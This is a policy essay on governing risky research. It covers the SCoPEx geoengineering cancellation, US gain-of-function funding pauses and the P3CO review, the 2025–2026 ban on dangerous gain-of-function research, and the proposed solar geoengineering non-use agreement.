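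No single community can decide whether the world should study solar geoengineering. Harvard kept its research programme after SCoPEx ended, and Keith is building a larger one in Chicago, with permission to hire ten professors. Public and private funders have since put much more money into the field. The Saami Council wanted the research to stop everywhere, but it achieved very little beyond the end of SCoPEx.

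Supporters of research make the more serious complaint that local vetoes stop open university work first. *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) quotes Gernot Wagner, a climate economist who used to run Harvard's programme, as saying that when responsible researchers withdraw they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors". Keith concluded from Sweden that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way", a remark Bedsworth quotes as a warning that research may move out of public view.

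Harvard published its plans for SCoPEx, named its funders and invited criticism, which gave opponents the information and time to organise. Talati contrasts British experiments under public oversight, which have drawn criticism and formal requests for information, with the start-up Stardust, which disclosed very little and until recently attracted little attention. State-backed experiments may be even harder to stop. Wake Smith, who studies how states might deploy the technology, argues in *Field Experiments* (2025) that opponents would struggle to deter them.

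But secrecy is a poor remedy, as the Alameda organisers found four months before Keith's remark was published. There is also no good evidence that cancelling SCoPEx led anyone else to start outdoor work. Make Sunsets was already releasing sulphur dioxide while SCoPEx was suspended but not yet cancelled, and its balloons were not a substitute for Harvard's measurements.

The clearer loss is the information that nobody collected. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist at the Carnegie Institution for Science, told Dunleavy that the worst outcome would be for someone to deploy solar geoengineering in haste without understanding the consequences. Keutsch's group had warned that the limitations of current models might make the technology look too good. If so, SCoPEx might have produced some results that supported its opponents' case.

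## Suspending funds while rules are written: gain-of-function research, 2011 to 2024

The Saami Council stopped a single flight, but a government that funds research can stop a whole class of experiments in every laboratory it supports. In October 2014, the United States suspended funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The suspension covered work expected to make certain viruses more harmful or more contagious, and it was to last until officials had written rules for such work.

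### The bird flu papers

The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. More than half of the people known to have caught it had died. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *One Study, Two Paths* that the true death rate may be lower, because the count leaves out anyone who never saw a doctor. Virologists feared that the virus might evolve to spread easily among people without becoming less deadly.

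Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set out to find genetic changes that would let H5N1 spread among mammals. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, they hoped health agencies could then watch for the same changes in wild viruses. Each team produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals influenza researchers most often use in place of people. The US government funded both projects, and Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts.

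The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. US officials asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts the government set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In December 2011 its 23 members voted unanimously to recommend that the journals remove the details needed to repeat the experiments before publishing. Their main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the likely benefits for treatments, vaccines and the monitoring of birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The board couldn't compel anyone, but the journals agreed. In return, *Science* asked for a written government plan to supply the missing details to scientists who needed them.

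In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The NSABB then reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice in March. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

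Most members had come to think the viruses less dangerous than they first seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp a more practical reason. There was no good international channel for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency wanted to take on the task. The limit on publication had come too late, as it had for the hydrogen bomb article, because the experiments were finished and the manuscripts written. In the same month as the reversal, the government told its funding agencies to screen proposals for work that others could misuse, so that any future dispute would arise before the experiments began.

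### The researchers' own moratorium

In January 2012, while the argument over publication continued, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues promised a 60-day pause on any work that could make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the research as safe and important but accepted that other people needed time to discuss it. The NSABB's chairman, Paul Keim, called this "an Asilomar moment".

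The researchers extended the pause when the 60 days ran out. Later that year three leading flu researchers called for an end to it, arguing that some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others soon would. The original group, with one more signatory, ended the pause in January 2013, a year after it began. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, issued its funding rules for H5N1 work the following month.

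Under those rules, officials above the funding agency had to approve any project expected to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. The project also had to meet seven conditions. Epstein thinks the most important was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a laboratory builds a virus that would almost certainly never evolve in nature, it creates a new danger and learns little about natural threats.

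The rules named a single virus and were soon out of date. In early 2013 another bird flu, H7N9, killed people in China, and 22 virologists announced that they wanted to do similar experiments on it (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014, *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*). HHS added H7N9 to the rules that August.

### The 2014 funding pause

A series of accidents in 2014 led to the next step, although none involved gain-of-function work. Federal laboratories sent out live anthrax samples that staff believed they had killed, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild bird flu culture with H5N1. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged governments to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had objectively assessed the risks. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied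 that such research was essential and could be done safely.

On 17 October the White House suspended new federal funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. According to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which officials hoped to do in less than a year. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause applied to every federal agency, so scientists could not avoid it by applying to a different one.

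The suspension was weaker for work already under way. HHS explained in a November question-and-answer document that the government had stopped projects it paid for by contract, but had only asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected, and the total later reached 21. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told reporters that 10 of these eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

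Officials may have exempted almost half the projects because they gave way too easily or because they had drawn the pause too broadly. The second explanation has some support, since the pause covered every influenza virus, not just the deadliest strains, and included work that made a virus more harmful to any mammal. Researchers often adapt a virus to mice to test vaccines or drugs, and that could fall within the definition even if the virus became no more dangerous to people. Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he needed guidance on which of his projects had to stop, and warned that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs.

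The pause changed how some researchers worked. Kawaoka told CIDRAP (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*) that his group had been using a system without live virus to study the changes that adapt bird flu to mammals. Once the pause ended, he planned to propose testing the same changes in the virus itself. Supporters of limits wanted this kind of shift to safer methods, but Kawaoka evidently thought the safer method left part of the question unanswered.

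The promised deliberation took much longer than a year. It included two public symposia, a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits by a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and a report by the NSABB, which gave its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. HHS adopted a review framework on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, after three years and two months. No other department adopted a framework, and Epstein argues that the pause therefore formally stayed in force for the rest of the government.

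### How large was the danger?

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, was the best-known scientific supporter of strict limits. He worried most that a laboratory worker would become infected without knowing it and go home. "A human is better at spreading viruses than an aerosol," he told Scientific American. He blamed past accidents on human mistakes, which better engineering would not prevent.

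Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, of Johns Hopkins, estimated this risk from recorded infections in laboratories at the second-highest level of containment. They calculated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier started from the same data but allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and calculated one pandemic every 33 billion years. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, gives both estimates and notes that 33 billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is more than a million times higher than Fouchier's.

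Gryphon's study was supposed to help settle such questions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports Gryphon's estimates that accidents in American research of this kind had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic in any year, and that 4 million to 80 million people would die if an unmodified flu virus escaped. Multiplying the low figures gives an average of 80 deaths a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 80,000. An official could use this range either to defend the research or to ban it. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, who both worked on the study, called for more basic research on laboratory safety.

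The benefits are just as hard to measure. Defenders of the research argue that flu viruses will acquire dangerous mutations anyway, and that scientists who have already seen those mutations in a laboratory can recognise them in a sick bird and prepare vaccines. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB when the pause ended, called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist". Lipsitch replied that the experiments had done almost nothing for preparedness. He accepted that only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread among ferrets, but he thought this knowledge was of little use because every strain in nature is different.

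Lipsitch also made an ethical argument. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) starts from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war statement of ethics for research on human subjects. The Code allows an experiment that endangers life only if the humanitarian benefits are large enough and no safer method could provide them. The paper applies this test to experiments that endanger the general public. The argument does not depend on an exact accident rate, but it does require some judgement about benefits, which experts dispute.

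GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked eight specialists about the research for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose them partly for their range of views, so the even split is weak evidence of scientific opinion as a whole. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one source and one of the specialists thought COVID-19 might have, and another specialist was sure it had.

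### How P3CO review worked

HHS called its new system the P3CO framework, short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. It applied when research proposed for HHS funding would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen likely to be both highly virulent and highly transmissible in people because somebody had enhanced it. Viruses found in nature did not count, however dangerous.

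A proposal went through five steps:

1. Scientific reviewers judged its merit in the usual way.
2. The funding agency decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen of this kind.
3. If so, the agency referred the proposal to a panel of HHS officials from several fields.
4. The panel considered eight criteria. Among other things, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, the potential benefits had to justify the risks, and there could be no safer method that worked equally well.
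5. The panel made a recommendation, and the agency decided whether to fund the work and on what terms.

The definition improved on the old lists of viruses in one respect, because it depended on what an experiment would produce rather than on which virus it started with. But Collins told reporters he did not see the policy as "a particularly significant change" from the exemptions of the previous three years.

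The panel reviewed four projects between 2017 and 2024. ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the panel, lists the outcomes in its public record, *Research Reviews*.

| Year of referral | Project | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 flu | Funded with changes |
| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu viruses in mammals | Funded with changes |
| 2019 | A wider programme of flu research and surveillance | Funded without the enhanced-pathogen work |
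| 2024 | Not public | Not funded |

The panel therefore did not automatically approve the projects that reached it. The official record contradicts Britschgi's (2025) claim, in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, that the panel let almost all of them proceed unmodified. The 2018 projects had been waiting since the 2014 pause, so the NIH referred only two new projects in seven years.

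### Why so few projects reached the panel

The definition covered only pathogens that were both highly virulent and highly transmissible, so a modified virus with the moderate death rate of COVID-19 might not have qualified. The framework also exempted surveillance and vaccine development, even if they produced an enhanced pathogen. When the framework came out, Inglesby objected that the purpose of an experiment does not change how dangerous the resulting virus is.

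The panel could consider only what a funding agency sent it, and every referral came from one NIH institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main funder of the research. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticised HHS for never explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The phrase could mean either that an experiment would more likely than not produce such a pathogen or that it certainly would. NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were clear enough, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

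The best-known proposal that the NIH did not refer was a grant for bat coronavirus research, part of which took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there combined parts of different bat viruses and tested the results in mice with a human receptor protein. The NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO applied, but it required the work to stop if a combined virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Epstein thinks the NIH was entitled to make this judgement under such a subjective rule. The NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too genetically different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have produced it. Nobody has definitive evidence of where that virus came from.

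A survey of biosafety professionals suggests that the panel missed much of the research it was meant to review. Of the 361 who answered the question, 63 said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several of them may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Epstein observes that either biosafety specialists did not know what the rule covered, or most of the work it covered never reached review.

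The low official count may understate how much research the rule restrained. According to GAO, an internal NIAID committee told researchers when a proposal would need departmental review and let them remove or change the risky part instead. Some may have done so, and others may never have applied.

### Recommendations in 2023, a policy in 2024

The NSABB reviewed the system during the pandemic and reported in March 2023. It advised the government to extend the system to pathogens that were only moderately transmissible or virulent, provided they posed a severe threat, and to end the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. It also recommended merging P3CO with the rules on research that others could misuse, and making the reviews more open.

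The White House science office adopted much of this in a policy of May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The policy dropped the blanket exemptions and defined a "reasonably anticipated" outcome as one that relevant experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". This definition removed the excuse that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. But funding agencies still chose which projects went to higher review, and the policy did not cover research without federal money.

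The policy also left out the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein finds this hard to explain. The policy still required benefits to justify risks, but without the pandemic requirement, a researcher could argue that basic knowledge might one day be valuable enough to justify almost any danger.

The policy was never tested in practice. Universities had prepared for it, but on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

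### Ending a pause by date or by rule

The researchers planned to pause for 60 days but continued past that date because the discussion wasn't finished. The government made the end of its pause depend on adopting a policy, which took more than three times as long as it had planned.

A fixed end date for a suspension puts pressure on whoever has to write the rules and protects researchers from an indefinite halt. But opponents of a limit can wait for the date, and if work resumes automatically, it may resume before anyone has learned anything. Ending the suspension only when a condition is met avoids this problem, but may leave nobody with a reason to hurry. The delay after 2014 mostly hurt scientists with paused projects and had very little effect on the officials who could end it.

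The wording of the condition for ending a pause also affects what must be settled first. The biologists of 1974 had tied their moratorium to the hazards, but the 2014 pause required only that the government finish deliberating and adopt a policy, so it could end, and did, without any agreement on the size of the risk. Inglesby told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see the framework working as intended before the moratorium ended. Such a trial could have shown how few projects the NIH would refer.

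A better design would combine a condition that outsiders can check with a deadline by which officials must either show that they have met the condition or renew the pause. Each renewal should require a new decision and a published reason, and urgent work should have a separate exemption, as it did in 2014.

### Telling a working review from a formality

A low number of reviews, as under P3CO, is a warning sign but not proof that too few projects are being reviewed. It needs to be compared with the number of projects that might have qualified, including those that researchers changed or withdrew to avoid review. The refusal rate can also mislead. The panel turned down the enhanced-pathogen work in two of its four cases, but whether that was strict depends on who selected the cases.

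If the agency that wants to fund a project also decides whether it needs review, someone independent should check a sample of the projects it did not refer. It should also be possible for a proposal to fail the review criteria. Lipsitch predicted that researchers could always show that no safer method existed, by defining their question so narrowly that only the dangerous experiment would answer it.

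All of this is harder to judge because HHS would not publish the qualifications of the panel's members or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, which is a good reason to withhold names but not fields of expertise. In January 2023, GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and share more about its reviews. By December 2025, HHS had done neither. In its 2026 report, GAO asked HHS to regularly publish figures on its risk reviews of pathogen research, including their outcomes. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

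## Prohibiting a category of research: the gain-of-function rules of 2025 and 2026

Under every American rule on gain-of-function research up to 2024, scientists could get a dangerous experiment funded by persuading officials that its benefits justified its risks. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, began to remove this option. It led in July 2026 to a ban on federal funding for a whole category of research.

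Under the White House order, agencies had to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research immediately in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any other country whose oversight fell short of American standards. They had to suspend the research in the United States at least until the White House science office replaced the 2024 policy, which it was due to do within 120 days, by 2 September 2025. Agency heads could make exceptions to the suspension but had to report each one.

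The order also required every life-science grant or contract to include a warning that a recipient that violated the rules could lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. A scientist's violation could also count as the employer's. Recipients had to agree that their compliance was "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Under that law, a university that knowingly lies about its compliance can owe three times what the government lost.

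The science office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. By then the projects that the NIH had suspended under the order had been on hold for about a year.

### Forty suspended projects

In June 2025 the NIH announced that it would end support for DGOF projects in the foreign countries covered by the order and suspend the rest. Staff at NIAID, one of its institutes, listed the projects that might meet the order's definition, then removed those they thought did not. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, told them to submit the full list. An NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* describes the staff's assessment as inappropriate and the pause as temporary.

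Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, cited press reports of more than 40 suspended awards and counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. According to the *Washington Post* reporting it cites, Memoli had put back nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe. He also sent the White House a list of 172 more awards that the NIH might suspend.

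A year later, the NIH said 40 projects from 2025 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article. Some of the others involved antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.

Tuberculosis kills about 1.3 million people a year, but few specialists consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it. Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 suspended studies because the research might make the bacterium resistant to drugs. Treatment Action Group replied that most of the 22 used common techniques to study how the bacterium already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and that some were meant to weaken it.

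Memoli's approach makes sense for a pause of a few weeks, since briefly stopping a harmless project does little harm and missing a dangerous one could do a great deal. It is much harder to defend after a year, when the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that all the flagged research would stay paused until the agency had worked out how to apply the new policy.

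### What the policy prohibits

The ban appears in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which is twelve pages long. Research counts as DGOF only if it meets both halves of a test. It must seek, achieve or run a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful
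2. disrupting a helpful immune response to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or rebuilding an agent that is eradicated or extinct

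The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The release of dangerous information can also count.

The list of outcomes covers a lot of ordinary microbiology. For instance, since Boyer and Cohen's plasmids, researchers have given bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance to identify the ones they have altered. The new policy also covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, whereas P3CO, the review system of 2017, covered only enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The requirement of serious consequences therefore has to separate dangerous work from routine work, but it is met if the work "could" have such consequences, with no minimum probability or number of deaths.

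A second category, "potential DGOF", covers research that might produce one of the seven outcomes without seeking it or running a substantial risk of it. The government can still fund this work after an outside review. The policy borrows a phrase from 2024 to explain what having the potential means, so the categories seem to work like this:

| Chance of a listed outcome, where serious consequences are possible | Category | Federal funding |
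|---|---|---|
| Researchers seek it, achieve it or run a "substantial risk" of it | DGOF | Prohibited |
| Experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Potential DGOF | Possible after outside review |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Neither | Allowed in the usual way |

No definition of "substantial risk" follows, although the line between a banned project and a reviewable one depends on it.

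A footnote makes the definition even less certain. According to the footnote, some research will help to produce medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. On one reading, a scientist who expects the work to lead to a useful vaccine can argue that it is not DGOF, while on another, the ban applies whatever the benefits, as bans usually do.

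### Three experiments under the test

Suppose a team wants to learn which genetic changes would let H5N1 bird flu pass through the air between mammals, as Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams did in 2011. This work would be DGOF because the team would be seeking greater transmissibility in a virus that could start a pandemic, so no reviewer could approve federal money for it. Officials can ask for a faster review of potential DGOF in an emergency or for national security, but the policy provides no exemption from the ban itself.

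The answer is less clear for milder flu work. Researchers who adapt a human flu strain to mice so they can test a vaccine deliberately change which species it infects. Whether the government may pay for this depends on whether the adapted strain could have serious consequences, and specialists might well disagree about particular strains.

Tuberculosis is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a study alters the bacterium's genes to learn which ones help it survive an antibiotic, and some of the altered bacteria become resistant to a drug that doctors use. That resistance is an outcome on the list. One could argue that the consequences would be small, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and resistant strains already infect people. One could also argue that "could" is an easy standard to meet, and that a strain resistant to the main drugs would remove the best reason to think tuberculosis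 is manageable. The policy does not specify whether to compare an altered microbe with its parent or with the worst strains already in circulation, though guidance on this would often settle the question.

On a literal reading of the test, a study like this one, which deliberately produces resistance, is either prohibited or entirely outside the rules, depending on whether serious consequences are judged possible. DGOF and potential DGOF both require that possibility, and they differ only in how likely the listed outcome is. In practice, doubtful cases will go to outside review. A study that only read the genes of resistant bacteria from patients would produce none of the seven outcomes and should fall outside the ban.

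Purely computational work is mostly exempt. A team may use software, including AI models, to design "novel forms of biological agents" as long as no foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. A team doing only computational work must still declare in writing that it is not DGOF, because the policy counts bioinformatics as life-science research.

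It is unclear how far the policy covers work that one group designs and another builds. The policy covers the second group if it wants a federal grant, but if a private company builds a design that federally funded scientists have published, the ban may apply to neither of them. The exemption protects vaccine and drug design, which use similar tools, but a design is much easier to pass on than a virus. The White House science office will set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biological projects.

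### Review, audits and penalties

Before applying for federal money, the scientist in charge of a project makes the first judgement, in writing, of whether the work might be DGOF or potential DGOF. If it might be, a committee at the scientist's institution helps prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members who know enough biology to review such work and have no conflict of interest. If a funding agency is interested in the proposal, the committee and the scientist then write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.

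The agency sends these to a single government-wide review board, which should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The board must publish its members' names and report on its recommendations every year. Both requirements improve on P3CO, whose panel stayed anonymous. According to Huxiu, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be able to assess their own work.

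That is only partly true. The agencies set up the board, officials may sit on it, and it makes recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the project. The policy's text on risk plans is also confusing. A plan must ensure that no DGOF takes place, which is sensible. But the definition adds that it is not a plan for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research", even though the board exists to allow some potential DGOF.

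P3CO's worst weakness was that nobody independent checked the projects agencies chose not to refer. Each year, the new board may audit up to 25% of "negative attestations", the written declarations that a project is not DGOF. If it audited the full 25% at random, a scientist who wrongly signed one declaration a year for four years would have a 68% chance of at least one audit (1 − 0.75⁴). But the policy sets no minimum, so the board could comply without auditing anything.

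If funded work unexpectedly turns into DGOF, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The order's penalties can apply to a failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF as well as to a deliberate lie, so a scientist could be penalized for an honest mistake.

This changes the incentives. Under P3CO, a funding agency lost nothing by deciding that a project did not need review. Now universities will probably send the board anything doubtful, because reporting too little could cost them five years of federal life-science money, while reporting too much may delay a scientist's work by some months. The P3CO panel reviewed four projects in seven years, whereas the NIH alone suspended about 40 awards in 2025 and flagged another 172. If even half of those came to the board in its first year, it might struggle to review each one within 90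 days.

### The edges of the ban

The ban applies only to federally funded research. The policy states in a footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all DGOF research in the United States. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must check all its research, whoever pays for it, and tell its main federal funder each year about any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF, but it doesn't have to stop that work. A company or institute with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and warned that not doing so may count against it if it later applies for federal money.

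The 2025 order set a deadline of 180 days, or 1 November 2025, for a strategy on research without federal funding and a proposal for any new law the strategy needed. The new policy came more than eight months after that deadline, and it provides only for a working group that will "explore" the options.

The policy also cannot bind other governments, though it encourages them to end DGOF research too. Because it is based on an executive order, a later president can replace it, as Trump replaced the 2024 policy.

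The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet done. Another footnote adds this to the first of the seven outcomes. Mirror organisms would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In theory they could threaten all living things, partly because immune systems might fail to recognise them. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against such research, and some scientists think a ban is premature.

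This limit was set in advance, like the one in 1974, and it should be easier to keep than a limit on flu research because no laboratory has to give up a working programme. It leaves some uncertainty for chemists who make mirror-image molecules for other purposes, such as longer-lasting drugs, but most of their work should fall outside the limit because the footnote refers to creating organisms.

### The autumn deadlines

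The policy came into the open on 28 July, eight days after its approval, and people have counted its deadlines from both dates.

| Task | Time allowed | Counting from approval | Counting from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the review board | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Institutions set up their own committees | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

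The policy is dated 20 July and counts each deadline from its "issuance", which favours the earlier column. Its opening pages give agency heads 180 days for implementation guidance, but a later section gives agencies 120 days for guidance to institutions.

The NIH appears to have missed the earlier date. On 24 November Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list for the school's researchers, still described the flagged research as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for agency guidance. The list was current to at least 13 November, because it included the guidance the NIH issued that day on the new DNA screening policy, only eight days after the policy appeared. It also had no entry for the creation of the review board, but that is weak evidence because a list of rules for grant holders might leave it out.

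The NIH has promised to lift the suspension as soon as the guidance and the review process are in place. By late November the first projects had been waiting for about sixteen months, more than a quarter of the term of a five-year grant.

### Support, criticism and replies

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. He also asked scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, whether or not it falls into a high-risk category.

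Although Lipsitch had argued for tighter control for more than a decade, he supported the 2025 order only cautiously, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. When the policy came out, Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, was no more certain. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes his comment to *Science* that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials applied it.

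The text allows both lenient and strict readings. A board that read the footnote on countermeasures generously could approve work close to the 2011 experiments because it might help to make a vaccine. Half the country's tuberculosis research could be stopped if a board took the word "could" literally. The agencies' guidance might rule out one or both readings.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins was harsher. She thinks the government intended the policy "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also objects that researchers can't always predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. The policy partly addresses this objection by considering only the results experts would expect and by providing a procedure for unexpected ones. But the same procedure threatens anyone who fails to recognise an unexpected result in time, which supports her concern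 that the policy will discourage research. There is less evidence that the government intended this effect. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical countermeasures, and a carelessly drafted definition could have caused much the same suspensions.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), the main professional body in the field, has opposed both the suspensions and the policy. In July 2025 it led a letter arguing that the suspended research was already closely scrutinised. Laboratory safety and scientific merit were closely reviewed, but given P3CO's record, the argument is a poor defence of the system for reviewing the most dangerous work.

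ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the attempt to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. But he argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that at home the government should invest in safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease. Lipsitch's older point about human mistakes is a strong reply for a flu virus, since a single mistake might lead to millions of infections. Segal has the better case for tuberculosis, because a single infected worker would be very unlikely to start a pandemic.

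## Seeking an international commitment: the solar geoengineering non-use agreement

The American ban on dangerous virus research covers only federally funded work. A national rule would be even less effective against solar geoengineering, because particles released by one country would affect everyone. Opponents of the technology therefore want governments to make a joint commitment against it. On 17 January 2022, more than 60 senior climate scientists and governance scholars called for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering.

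By 2022 the taboo that Crutzen challenged in 2006 had mostly gone. A committee of the US National Academies had recommended a national research programme in 2021. *Solar geoengineering* (Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) set out the case for the non-use agreement and called the growing demand for research "cause for alarm".

### Why they think nobody could govern it fairly

Biermann and his co-authors list physical risks, such as changes in rainfall, but their main argument is political. Anyone who cooled the planet would have to decide where to release the particles, how much cooling to aim for, how long to continue and who should pay for any damage. The results would affect every country, some much more than others, so they conclude that every country must share control of these decisions. The most vulnerable nations would need collective veto rights, because they don't think it would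 be enough to consult poor countries, whose people would suffer most from a mistake.

No existing institution could control solar geoengineering fairly. The UN General Assembly's decisions are not binding. The Security Council can act against threats to peace, but not against any of its five permanent members. The United States and Russia are unlikely to accept a system in which each country has one vote, and nobody has found an alternative that everyone accepts. A country that lost the argument might try to warm the planet again. Fair control would require new organisations with enforcement powers that no international body has ever had.

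Their other main worry is that the mere prospect of cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions by giving energy companies and oil-dependent governments an excuse to delay.

Biermann and colleagues set a very demanding standard. The most vulnerable countries have no veto over the greenhouse gas emissions already changing their climate, so rejecting geoengineering for lack of consent leaves them with changes they didn't consent to either. The researchers answer that nobody can achieve climate justice by serving one part of it while violating another. Their position is consistent, but a farmer facing extreme heat might reasonably prefer an unfair remedy to no remedy.

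Enforcement is a harder problem for advocates of a non-use agreement. If international institutions are too weak to control a great power's cooling programme, they are also too weak to stop one. The best reply is that non-use is much simpler to agree on, because governments that promise not to cool the planet don't have to settle on a temperature or a compensation scheme, and they can begin without the countries that refuse.

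### Five commitments

Governments that joined would promise to:

1. stop their national funding agencies from supporting the development of the technology, at home or through international institutions
2. ban outdoor experiments in areas under their jurisdiction
3. refuse patents on the technology, including supporting equipment such as aircraft refitted to release particles
4. not deploy the technology, even if somebody else developed it
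5. oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions, including in the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

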